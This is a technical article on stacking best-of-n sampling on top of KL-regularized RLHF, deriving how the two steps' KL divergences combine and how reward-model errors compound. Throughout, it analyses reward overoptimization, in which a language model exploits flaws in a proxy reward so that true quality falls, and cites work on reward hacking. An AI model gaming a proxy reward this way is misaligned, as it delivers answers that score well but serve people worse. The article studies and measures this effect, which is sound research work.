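# Best-of-n sampling on top of KL-regularized RLHF: how divergence and reward overoptimization add up

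## The two steps and the question of their combined effect

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's comparisons of a language model's answers, fit a reward model that predicts which answer a person would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without further training. It draws n answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Both methods shift the output toward answers the reward model rates highly and away from the output of the model the developers started with.

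Developers often combine the two steps. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that best-of-n works naturally on top of RLHF-tuned models, and Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Developers usually limit the first step with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model has moved from its starting point, and limit the second by choosing n. Even with both limits, it is not obvious how far the system has moved in total, or how much of the reward model's error the two steps have exploited together.

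### One prompt through the pipeline

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that OpenAI trained to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). One of its examples is a Reddit post by a nervous 20-year-old who has his first ever date the next day. He and the woman will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he asks what to bring and what to do.

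The team started with a supervised model, fine-tuned on posts paired with the posters' own summaries. This model is the reference policy, $\pi_0$, where "policy" means the model regarded as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. For the beach post, it produced an adequate summary that mentioned the date, the beach and the two questions but left out the cycling and the nerves.

Next comes the reward model. Labelers saw pairs of summaries and picked the better one; the team released about 65,000 such comparisons. The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. Training minimizes the average of

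$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the summary that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Only differences between scores have a meaning in it, so Stiennon's team shifted the scale until the human-written summaries averaged zero. An earlier version of the recipe, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had people choose among four answers instead of two.

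In the third step, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the supervised model to increase its score minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. This produces the tuned policy, $\pi_1$, whose summary of the beach post did include the cycling and the nerves. Across the dataset, labelers preferred summaries from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger.

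Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n, but they drew the candidates from the supervised model. To stack the two steps, a developer instead draws n summaries from $\pi_1$, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. The returned summaries follow a new distribution, the stacked policy $\pi_2$, even though the network's weights have not changed.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) applies best-of-n sampling to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already tuned. The researchers drew 32 answers per prompt and had their own reward model pick the best of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. This setup differs from the simple case in two ways. Their reward model had not guided Meta's tuning, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off unlikely tokens. These sampling settings shift the output toward the model's more probable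 answers, a change that neither the training penalty nor n measures.

### KL divergence

For a policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_0$, the KL divergence on a prompt $x$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_0$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

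Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, a device that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, also use. Suppose that $\pi_0$ gives each answer half the time and that, after tuning, $\pi_1$ gives A three quarters of the time. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_0)=0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.5}+0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.5}\approx 0.304-0.173=0.131\text{ nats}.$$

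A policy that always gave A would have a KL divergence of $\log 2\approx 0.693$ nats from $\pi_0$, the maximum in this example. The order of the two policies matters, and averaging over answers from $\pi_0$ instead gives 0.144 nats. RLHF averages over the tuned policy's answers, so the penalty is large when the tuned policy often gives answers that the reference policy would rarely give.

KL divergence is the standard measure of how far tuning has moved a model, but computing it exactly would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible for a real model. Instead, as Lambert explains, developers sample answers from the model in training and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. This estimate can miss changes that a reader would notice at once. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports large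 variation in response length that did not show up in estimated KL, and notes that policies with the same KL may behave very differently.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from $\pi_0$, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to $\pi_0$. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

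With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential tilt. It keeps every answer that $\pi_0$ could give and multiplies its probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of A by $\exp(1/\beta)$. At β ≈ 0.91 that factor is 3, so the policy in the example above, with its odds of three to one, is exactly what RLHF at β ≈ 0.91 aims for.

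The reason why the tilt is optimal takes only a few lines, and an appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives them in full. If we substitute the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective, it becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is at most zero, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical (Gibbs' inequality). So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

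Real training only approximates this optimum. PPO takes small steps based on sampled answers, and a network with a fixed set of weights may be unable to represent the tilt. Korbak and colleagues distinguish failures where the target is wrong, because the reward does not capture what people want, from failures where training does not reach the target. They concede that their account does not explain some observed behavior, such as an earlier finding that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training. A theorem about best-of-n on top of the exact tilt therefore applies to a deployed model only to the extent that training came close to that tilt.

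### Proxy reward, true reward and overoptimization

The score $r$ is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, the quality that developers care about and can observe only through costly human judgment. Controlled experiments avoid this cost by using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimization occurs when a system optimizes the proxy so far that the true reward lags behind it and eventually falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized model does score better on new prompts, but its score no longer tracks quality.

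Reward models inevitably make some errors, so an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder a system selects on the score, the more overrated answers it can find. Liu and colleagues make this point about both steps. They describe tuned policies that drift toward repetitive or verbose answers, and they warn that best-of-n can make the problem worse, especially as n grows.

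The two-answer example shows how the steps can compound a single mistake. Suppose people prefer B on this prompt, but the reward model scores A higher. The reference policy gives A, the worse answer, half the time, and tuning raises that to 75%. Best-of-2 on top of tuning returns B only if both draws are B, which happens one time in sixteen, so the stacked policy gives A about 94% of the time. On every prompt where the reward model is right, the same arithmetic makes the better answer more likely, so the net effect depends on how often the reward model errs among the answers the system can reach.

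The KL penalty is partly a defense against such errors. According to Stiennon and colleagues, it is meant both to preserve variety and to keep the policy from producing answers too different from those the reward model saw in training. Best-of-n sampling on top of the tuned policy has no such penalty.

### Two baselines

The penalty in RLHF measures distance from $\pi_0$. For best-of-n, researchers usually quote $\log n-(n-1)/n$ as the distance from the policy that supplied the candidates, though Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares this formula for best-of-n with the divergence from the initial model for PPO, which is fair as long as both methods start from the same model. When the candidates come from $\pi_1$, however, the formula bounds the distance from $\pi_1$ and not the distance from $\pi_0$.

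In the two-answer example we can compute everything exactly:

| Comparison | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Tuned policy from reference policy | 0.131 |
| Stacked policy (n = 2) from tuned policy | 0.123 |
| Stacked policy (n = 2) from reference policy | 0.459 |

Adding the first two figures gives 0.253, a little over half of the true total. When both steps use the same reward, as here, the main concern is that the sum will be too low. It may not be too low when selection uses a different reward model, because selection can then partly undo the effect of tuning.

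This matters because developers commonly set β and n separately. They set β for a training run, where a chart of the divergence from $\pi_0$ helps them judge whether the run has gone too far. They set n at deployment, where they mainly consider cost and delay. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* describes the difference as one between explicit and implicit control. It counts implicit control as an advantage for best-of-n, since a procedure that never optimizes against an estimate of KL cannot exploit errors in that estimate. The drawback in a stacked system is that it gives no measure of the total divergence. A developer who sees a modest divergence on the training chart and gets a modest figure from the formula may believe that the deployed system is closer to the reference policy than it is. Lambert observes that one can measure the divergence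 of best-of-n from any policy, so the developer could in principle find the total, but only by measuring it against $\pi_0$.

### Three hypotheses

The two steps may amount to one step of different strength, either RLHF from $\pi_0$ with a smaller β or best-of-n from $\pi_0$ with a larger n. There is good theoretical reason to consider this, since two exponential tilts with the same reward combine into another exponential tilt because their exponents add. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites proofs that best-of-n comes asymptotically close to the tilt when both start from the same model, the rewards are bounded and certain regularity conditions hold. In the two-answer example, the stacked policy is identical to best-of-4 from $\pi_0$ and to the tilt at β ≈ 0.37. That proves little, though, because with two answers any policy that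 favors A without excluding B is a tilt for some β. A real model has a vast number of possible answers, and two policies can have the same average reward but distribute probability quite differently. A test of the equivalence is to compare the true reward of the stacked policy with that of a single-step policy at the same divergence from $\pi_0$.

A second hypothesis is that the effects of the two steps add, so that the total divergence is the sum of their separate divergences and the total quality lost to reward-model error is the sum of their separate losses. A developer who sets a separate limit for each step assumes this, perhaps without noticing. The table above shows that this is not exactly true for divergence. It could still be a tolerable approximation for real models, or hold better for lost quality than for divergence.

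Finally, the steps may interact, so that neither description holds. Tuning changes which answers are available for selection and may leave fewer distinct ones. *InfAlign* (2024) gives one reason to expect an interaction. Standard RLHF optimizes a policy as if users would see a single random answer from it, but under best-of-n they see a selected one. The paper proves that the best policy to train for a given inference procedure solves the ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward. It reports that such transformations improve win rates by up to 3–8% for best-of-n and for a jailbreaking variant of it. If selection only made tuning stronger, changing β should be enough, without transforming the reward.

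## The KL cost of best-of-n sampling by itself

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the policy that supplies its candidates is $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats. It depends only on n, so a developer can calculate it without sampling. The formula is accurate when the n candidates almost never repeat, but it can be far too high when they often do, which is more likely after tuning.

### Where the formula comes from

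For a fixed prompt, let $\pi$ be the policy that supplies the candidates. An answer's rank $u$ is the share of $\pi$'s answers that score no higher, so an answer with $u=0.9$ scores at least as well as 90% of them. If scores vary continuously, with no ties and no single answer that has appreciable probability, the rank of an answer sampled from $\pi$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for any reward model and prompt.

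Best-of-n returns the highest of n independent ranks. The highest rank is below $u$ only if all n of them are, which happens with probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $n\,u^{n-1}$. A single draw has density 1. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by $n\,u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winners:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

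The last step uses the fact that the winner's average $\log u$ is $-1/n$.

The first term, $\log n$, is the divergence of a policy that draws only from the top $1/n$ of $\pi$'s answers. Best-of-n is less strict, since for large n its winner falls in that top slice only about 63% of the time. The second term is the resulting reduction in divergence, which approaches one nat as n grows. Doubling n doubles the compute but adds a little under 0.69 nats of divergence.

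The KL divergence measures how strongly best-of-n sampling selects among answers, and it does not depend on the quality of the reward model. A reward model that gave each answer its own fixed but meaningless score would produce the same divergence as a perfect one.

### Answers that repeat

Text is discrete, and some answers have a sizeable probability. Several well-known studies, including the one by Stiennon and colleagues, nevertheless treated the formula as exact. To prove that it is only an upper bound, Beirami and colleagues start from the exact probability that best-of-n returns an answer $y$. This happens when all n draws score at or below $y$ but not all of them score strictly below it, so

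$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that one draw from $\pi$ scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that makes the reason easier to see. Each discrete answer covers an interval of ranks, so going from ranks to answers discards the position inside the interval. Discarding information can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions (the data processing inequality). The divergence between answers is therefore at most the divergence between ranks, which the formula gives exactly. The proof also covers cases where different answers have the same score.

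In the example with two equally likely answers, best-of-n returns the lower-scored one with probability $2^{-n}$, so the divergence is

$$\log 2-h(2^{-n}),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This stays below the maximum of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats for every n, while the formula grows without limit.

The same kind of cap exists for any policy whose top-scored answer has a positive probability $p$. The top-scored answer's probability is multiplied by a larger factor than any other answer's. Its probability cannot exceed 1, so that factor is at most $1/p$ and the divergence is at most $\log(1/p)$. The table compares the formula with the two-answer example and with a policy whose top-scored answer has probability 0.1. All figures are in nats.

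| n | Formula | Two equally likely answers (exact) | Top-scored answer has probability 0.1 (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.76 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

In the last column, the formula is nearly right at n = 4 because four draws rarely include the top answer twice. At n = 64, the draws contain about six copies of it on average, and the formula is too high by almost 0.9 nats. The true KL divergence levels off at $\log 10\approx 2.30$. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true value grows roughly as $\log(np)$ once n is large compared with $1/p$.

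They also give a condition under which the formula is safe. The gap is at most

$$2n(n-1)\,e^{-H_2},\qquad H_2=-\log\sum_y \pi(y)^2.$$

$H_2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how widely $\pi$ spreads its probability, and $e^{-H_2}$ is the chance that two independent draws from $\pi$ give the same answer. Since n draws form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs. It guarantees an error below 0.1 nats at n = 64 only if two draws coincide less than about once in 80,000 times. In the two-answer example they coincide half the time, so the bound at n = 4 is 12 nats, which is too large to be useful because the formula itself gives only 0.64 nats.

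*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* acknowledges the correction but treats the formula as nearly exact because a language model has a vast number of possible answers, each with low probability. That is reasonable for long, open-ended answers, but it depends heavily on how predictable the text is. If answers are 48 tokens long and each token independently matches between two draws 80% of the time, two whole answers will coincide about once in 45,000 pairs, and the formula will be off by at most 0.18 nats at n = 64. If the tokens match 90% of the time, two answers will coincide about once in 157 pairs, and the bound rises to 51 nats, which is too large to guarantee that the formula is nearly exact.

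### Candidates from a tuned policy

RLHF tends to make answers more predictable in this way. When both steps use the same reward model, tuning raises the probability of the answers that selection would favor, and tuned models often give less varied answers in general. Suppose an answer with the top score has probability 0.001 under the reference policy and 0.1 under the tuned policy. Tuning has then lowered the cap on the KL divergence that selection adds from 6.91 nats to 2.30. In the earlier two-answer example, where the tuned policy gives A three quarters of the time, the cap falls from 0.69 nats to $\log(4/3)\approx 0.29$, and the formula at n = 64 gives about eleven times the true value. The lower cap does not mean the deployed system is closer to $\pi_0$, because tuning has already moved the policy away from it.

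Beirami and colleagues compared the formula with the exact divergence for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on four prompts from the Alpaca dataset, and found large gaps. On prompts that allow little variety, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at an n of about 20. But they picked the prompts by hand. They also scored each answer by its log-probability under the model, so the most probable answer scored highest and the cap took effect at a smaller n. They saw similar trends when they rewarded short answers instead. The experiment shows that the correction can matter for the kind of model that companies deploy, but it doesn't show how often it matters in ordinary use.

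The average divergence over a mixture of prompts also stays below the formula's value. For a service that handles many short factual questions, selection may therefore add much less divergence on average than the formula gives for its n, even if the formula is nearly right for the service's essays and stories.

The exact cost is usually out of reach, since it requires the score and probability of every possible answer. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the probability $\varepsilon$ that $\pi$ gives to the answer that best-of-n returned:

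$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

This expression would be the exact divergence if the top-scored answer had probability $\varepsilon$ and no other answer repeated. The first term comes from all the other answers and the second from the top-scored one. The expression approaches the usual formula as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ as n grows. If $\varepsilon$ is the true probability of the top-scored answer, the expression is a proven upper bound on the divergence, and the last column of the table uses it this way. In practice nobody knows which answer has the top score, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned answer instead and averages the result over many samples.

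The estimate never exceeds the formula, and it follows the true divergence closely in the team's numerical examples. The team conjectures that the estimate's average is an upper bound on the true divergence, which tens of thousands of randomly generated trials support but no one on the team has proved. A single estimate can be noisy when a good answer is rare. In one example, the three best answers have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1. The true divergence rises in steps as n becomes large enough to find each answer, while the estimate depends on whether a given batch contains it. In a stacked system, $\varepsilon$ is the answer's probability under the tuned policy.

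### Best-of-n as an exponential tilt

The multiplier from the derivation can also be written as

$$n\,u^{n-1}=n\,\exp\!\big((n-1)\log u\big).$$

This has the same form as the optimum of KL-regularized RLHF, with $\log u$ as the reward and $\beta=1/(n-1)$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024), which introduces a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, derives this correspondence. For example, $\beta$ is 1 for best-of-2 and 1/63 for best-of-64. For discrete answers, the constant $n$ in front becomes a correction factor between 1 and $n$ that varies by answer.

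Unlike the raw score, log rank depends only on the order of the answers. Doubling every score therefore leaves best-of-n unchanged, whereas in RLHF it is equivalent to halving β. Log rank also separates bad answers much more sharply than good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to $\log u$, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th adds only 0.009. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make best-of-n less vulnerable than standard RLHF to flaws in the reward model. They also point out that best-of-n applied to a best-of-n policy is the same as best-of-$n^2$ from the original policy, so repeated selection gives another best-of-n policy with a larger n.

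A tilt in log rank is rarely a tilt in raw reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that, for continuous scores, the two coincide only if the probability of scoring at most $r$ is

$$F(r)=\exp\!\left(\frac{r-b}{\beta(n-1)}\right)\quad\text{for } r\le b,$$

where $b$ is a maximum score. The scores would have to crowd together just below a ceiling and thin out exponentially beneath it.

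Normally distributed scores do not meet this condition, and they illustrate how much the two policies can differ. Best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations and roughly halves the spread. A raw-reward tilt with the same divergence of 1.84 nats raises the average by 1.92 standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. Best-of-16 therefore achieves 92% of the possible gain in average score at that divergence, but only 2% of its answers score more than three standard deviations above the original average, compared with about 14% of the tilt's.

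### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

No policy can have a higher expected reward than the raw-reward tilt at the same divergence. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that best-of-n approaches this optimum as answers get longer, in the sense that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by the number of tokens m, goes to zero. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that each token is independent of the ones before it, the reward is a sum over tokens, and n grows as $e^{m\delta}$, where δ is the divergence budget in nats per token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to tokens that depend on a limited stretch of preceding text, with a reward that adds up over neighboring steps. Neither theorem is very informative for n = 64 and an answer of 500 tokens, where δ is only about 0.008.

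The numerical evidence is more encouraging, but it also depends on the scores. For randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 answers, Yang and colleagues found that best-of-n was never more than 0.01 nats from the tilt with the same divergence budget, for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten answers, the distance stayed below 0.5 nats. But they define the reward as the logarithm of a probability. Logarithms of uniformly random numbers have the exponential distribution for which the two policies coincide, so this could explain part of the close match, depending on how the team generated its examples. In the bell-curve example above, the distance is 0.29 nats.

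Best-of-n does better still when the aim is to beat a single answer from $\pi$ as often as possible, rather than to maximize the average score. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, it wins with probability $n/(n+1)$ when scores are continuous. The best possible policy at the same divergence, a tilt in the rank $u$ itself, wins less than one percentage point more often, and the gap is largest at n = 2. Here, as in the other optimality results, success is measured by the reward used for selection, so the result does not show that best-of-n is nearly optimal for true reward when the proxy is wrong.

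*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a variant of best-of-n that approximates the raw-reward tilt. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring of n answers, the variant picks one at random with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. As n grows, its output distribution converges to the exact tilt with β = λ. The KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and in general no faster. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\lambda))/n$. With n = 64, this bound is 0.02 nats at λ = 0.5 but 86 nats at λ = 0.1, which is too loose to be useful. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit as λ goes to zero, so the guarantee does not extend to it. In an example with three answers of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, ordinary best-of-n falls short of the best tradeoff between reward and divergence until n reaches about 50.

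The effect of selecting among a tuned policy's samples depends on the selection rule. If the policy is exactly tilted by the reward, soft selection with enough candidates adds a second tilt in the same raw reward. Ordinary best-of-n instead adds a tilt in the log of each response's reward rank under the tuned policy.

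## How the divergences of the two steps combine

In the two-answer example, the total divergence was much larger than the sum of the two steps' separate divergences. But the total splits exactly into parts that a developer can measure. If both steps use the same reward model and training has reached the exact tilt, the part missing from this sum can be about as large as the sum itself.

### The exact split

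The split is an elementary calculation. The total divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_2/\pi_0)$ over answers from the stacked policy. This log-ratio equals $\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)+\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_1)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_2}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_1(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right].$$

The first term is the cost of selection, which is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The second looks like the divergence from RLHF, but it averages over different answers. The RLHF divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ over ordinary answers from the tuned policy, while the second term here is the average over the winners. The cross term is the difference between these two averages:

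$$C=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right].$$

Up to this point nothing depends on how the developer trained $\pi_1$ or chose among its answers. If $\pi_1$ is the exact tilt for a reward $r_1$, then $\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)=r_1/\beta-\log Z$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this relation to write a tilt's KL divergence as its average reward divided by β, minus $\log Z$. In the cross term, $\log Z$ cancels, which leaves

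$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_0)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_1)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[r_1]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_1]}{\beta}.$$

The cross term is therefore the amount by which selection raises the average RLHF reward, divided by β. In the two-answer example, best-of-2 raises the probability of A from 0.75 to 0.9375. A scores one point more than B, so the average reward rises by 0.1875. Dividing by β ≈ 0.91 gives 0.206 nats, which is the difference between the sum of the separate divergences (0.253) and the true total (0.459).

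Because the cross term is the gain in reward divided by β, a small gain can make it large. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried values of β from 0.03 to 0.08 when they tuned a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. Suppose a model is the exact tilt at β = 0.06 and selection raises its average reward by 0.5. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.5 means a labeler would prefer the better summary 62% of the time. The cross term is then 8.3 nats, while the divergence of best-of-16 from the tuned model is at most 1.84 nats.

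### When the cross term is positive, zero or negative

If selection uses the same reward as RLHF, the cross term cannot be negative for an exact tilt. The best of n answers scores at least as high as a random one of them, so selection cannot lower the average reward. It leaves the average unchanged only if n is 1 or all of the tuned policy's answers to the prompt have the same score. Otherwise, selection raises the average, and the total divergence exceeds the sum of the two steps' divergences.

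The cross term is zero, and the two divergences add exactly, if selection does not change the average RLHF reward. This happens, for example, if the selection score is statistically independent of $r_1$ among the tuned policy's answers. A developer might tune a model for helpfulness and then select on an unrelated property of style.

The cross term is negative when selection favors answers that RLHF made less likely. Suppose the selection score in the two-answer example ranks B above A. Best-of-2 now returns A only if both draws are A, so A's probability falls from 75% to 56%. Selection adds 0.083 nats, but the cross term subtracts 0.206. Selection therefore almost undoes the tuning, reducing the divergence from $\pi_0$ from 0.131 nats for the tuned policy to 0.008 nats for the stacked policy.

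### Estimating the total from logged probabilities

The split also lets a developer measure the total divergence without computing the probability of an answer under $\pi_2$. For each prompt in a test set, the developer draws n answers from the tuned policy and picks the winner. Sampling already gives the winner's log-probability under $\pi_1$, and one pass of the text through the reference model gives its log-probability under $\pi_0$. The average difference over many prompts estimates the second term of the split.

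The developer can use the usual formula for the first term, the divergence due to selection. The formula is an upper bound, so the estimated total is too, apart from sampling error. If answers repeat often, the estimator from Beirami and colleagues is likely to be closer to the true value, and the developer has already logged the probability it needs.

To find the cross term separately, the developer also runs the losing answers through the reference model. The average log-ratio over all n candidates estimates the divergence due to RLHF, and subtracting it from the winners' average gives the cross term. If the winners average 5.5 nats and all candidates average 2.0, the cross term is 3.5 nats. Comparing answers to the same prompt also removes some noise, because a prompt on which RLHF changed the model a lot raises both averages.

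*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) recommends a "Rao-Blackwellized" estimate of KL for RLHF training, which adds almost no computation but cannot be used for best-of-n. At each position in an answer, this method averages the log-ratio over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled token. This requires the next-token probabilities of the policy that produced the answers. They are available for the tuned policy but not for best-of-n, which chooses among whole answers. The average log-ratio over best-of-n winners must therefore be estimated from complete sampled answers, which makes it noisier.

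The log-probabilities also have to come from the distribution that the developer actually samples from. If the developer samples at a temperature of 0.6 and removes unlikely tokens, $\pi_1$ is the sharpened and truncated distribution, and using the raw model's log-probabilities would give the wrong total divergence.

### Two exponential tilts

If both steps are tilts with the same reward, the hypothesis that they amount to one stronger step is exactly true. A second tilt that starts from $\pi_1$ multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta_2)$, on top of the factor $\exp(r/\beta_1)$ from the first. The result is a single tilt of $\pi_0$ with

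$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta_1}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}.$$

Two steps with a coefficient of 0.5 each are equivalent to one with 0.25, so the combined penalty is weaker than either penalty alone. Two penalties restrain a model more than one only if both appear in the same objective and both measure divergence from $\pi_0$, in which case the coefficients add up to 1.0.

The optimum of the second training run depends on the policy from which the penalty measures divergence, not on the weights from which the run starts. If a developer starts from $\pi_1$ but still measures the penalty from $\pi_0$, the optimum is the tilt of $\pi_0$ at $\beta_2$, just as it would be without the first run.

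Normally distributed rewards make the difference concrete. If the reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under $\pi_0$, a tilt shifts the mean to $1/\beta$, leaves the spread unchanged and costs $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats. These are standard properties of the normal distribution. The three arrangements with coefficients of 0.5 then have very different totals:

| Arrangement | Equivalent β | KL divergence from $\pi_0$ (nats) |
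|---|---|---|
| Both penalties toward $\pi_0$ in one objective | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second run starts from $\pi_1$, penalty toward $\pi_0$ | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Second run starts from $\pi_1$, penalty toward $\pi_1$ | 0.25 | 8.0 |

In the last row, each step costs 2 nats by itself and the cross term supplies the other 4.

Developers use the last arrangement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs in which the KL term gradually dominates the loss and the policy almost stops changing. Developers fix this by periodically replacing the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the model. After each reset, the KL divergence from the new reference restarts at zero, although the model is no closer to its starting point.

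One can also apply the second tilt without training. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the fact that the log-ratio of an exactly tilted policy to $\pi_0$ already contains the reward. Multiplying $\pi_0$ by the ratio $\pi_1/\pi_0$ raised to a power λ gives the tilt at β/λ, so λ = 2 has the same effect as a second tilt of the original strength. For a real model, they approximate this one token at a time by combining the two models' outputs before turning them into probabilities. They report that the results are very similar to those of models retrained at the corresponding β. In an illustration with Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, the text began to lose coherence at λ = 10, which corresponds to a tenth of the original penalty.

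The exponents also add when the rewards differ. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm that penalizes each new policy's divergence from the last one. Its policy after k phases is proportional to the exponential of the sum of k different value estimates. For two RLHF runs with different reward models, the exponent is $r_1/\beta_1+r_2/\beta_2$. The result is still a single tilt, but changing β in the first run can reproduce it only if the second reward is a rescaled version of the first, up to a constant for each prompt.

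Ackermann and colleagues tested whether real training follows this rule. The same algebra shows that k runs with a coefficient β, each penalized for divergence from the previous run's final model, have the same optimum as a single run at β/k. The team trained two one-billion-parameter Pythia models, one at β = 0.06 with a fixed reference and the other at β = 0.3 with the reference reset every 200 steps. At step 1,200, where they expected the two to match, the proxy rewards were roughly similar, but a gold reward model scored the model with resets significantly higher.

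No fixed β in their sweep matched the resets at the same divergence from the initial model. They also tried keeping $\pi_0$ as the reference and lowering the penalty to β/i in stage i, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as in the run with resets. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets. Their explanation is that long training within each stage leads the model to regions where small changes in its weights hardly affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate.

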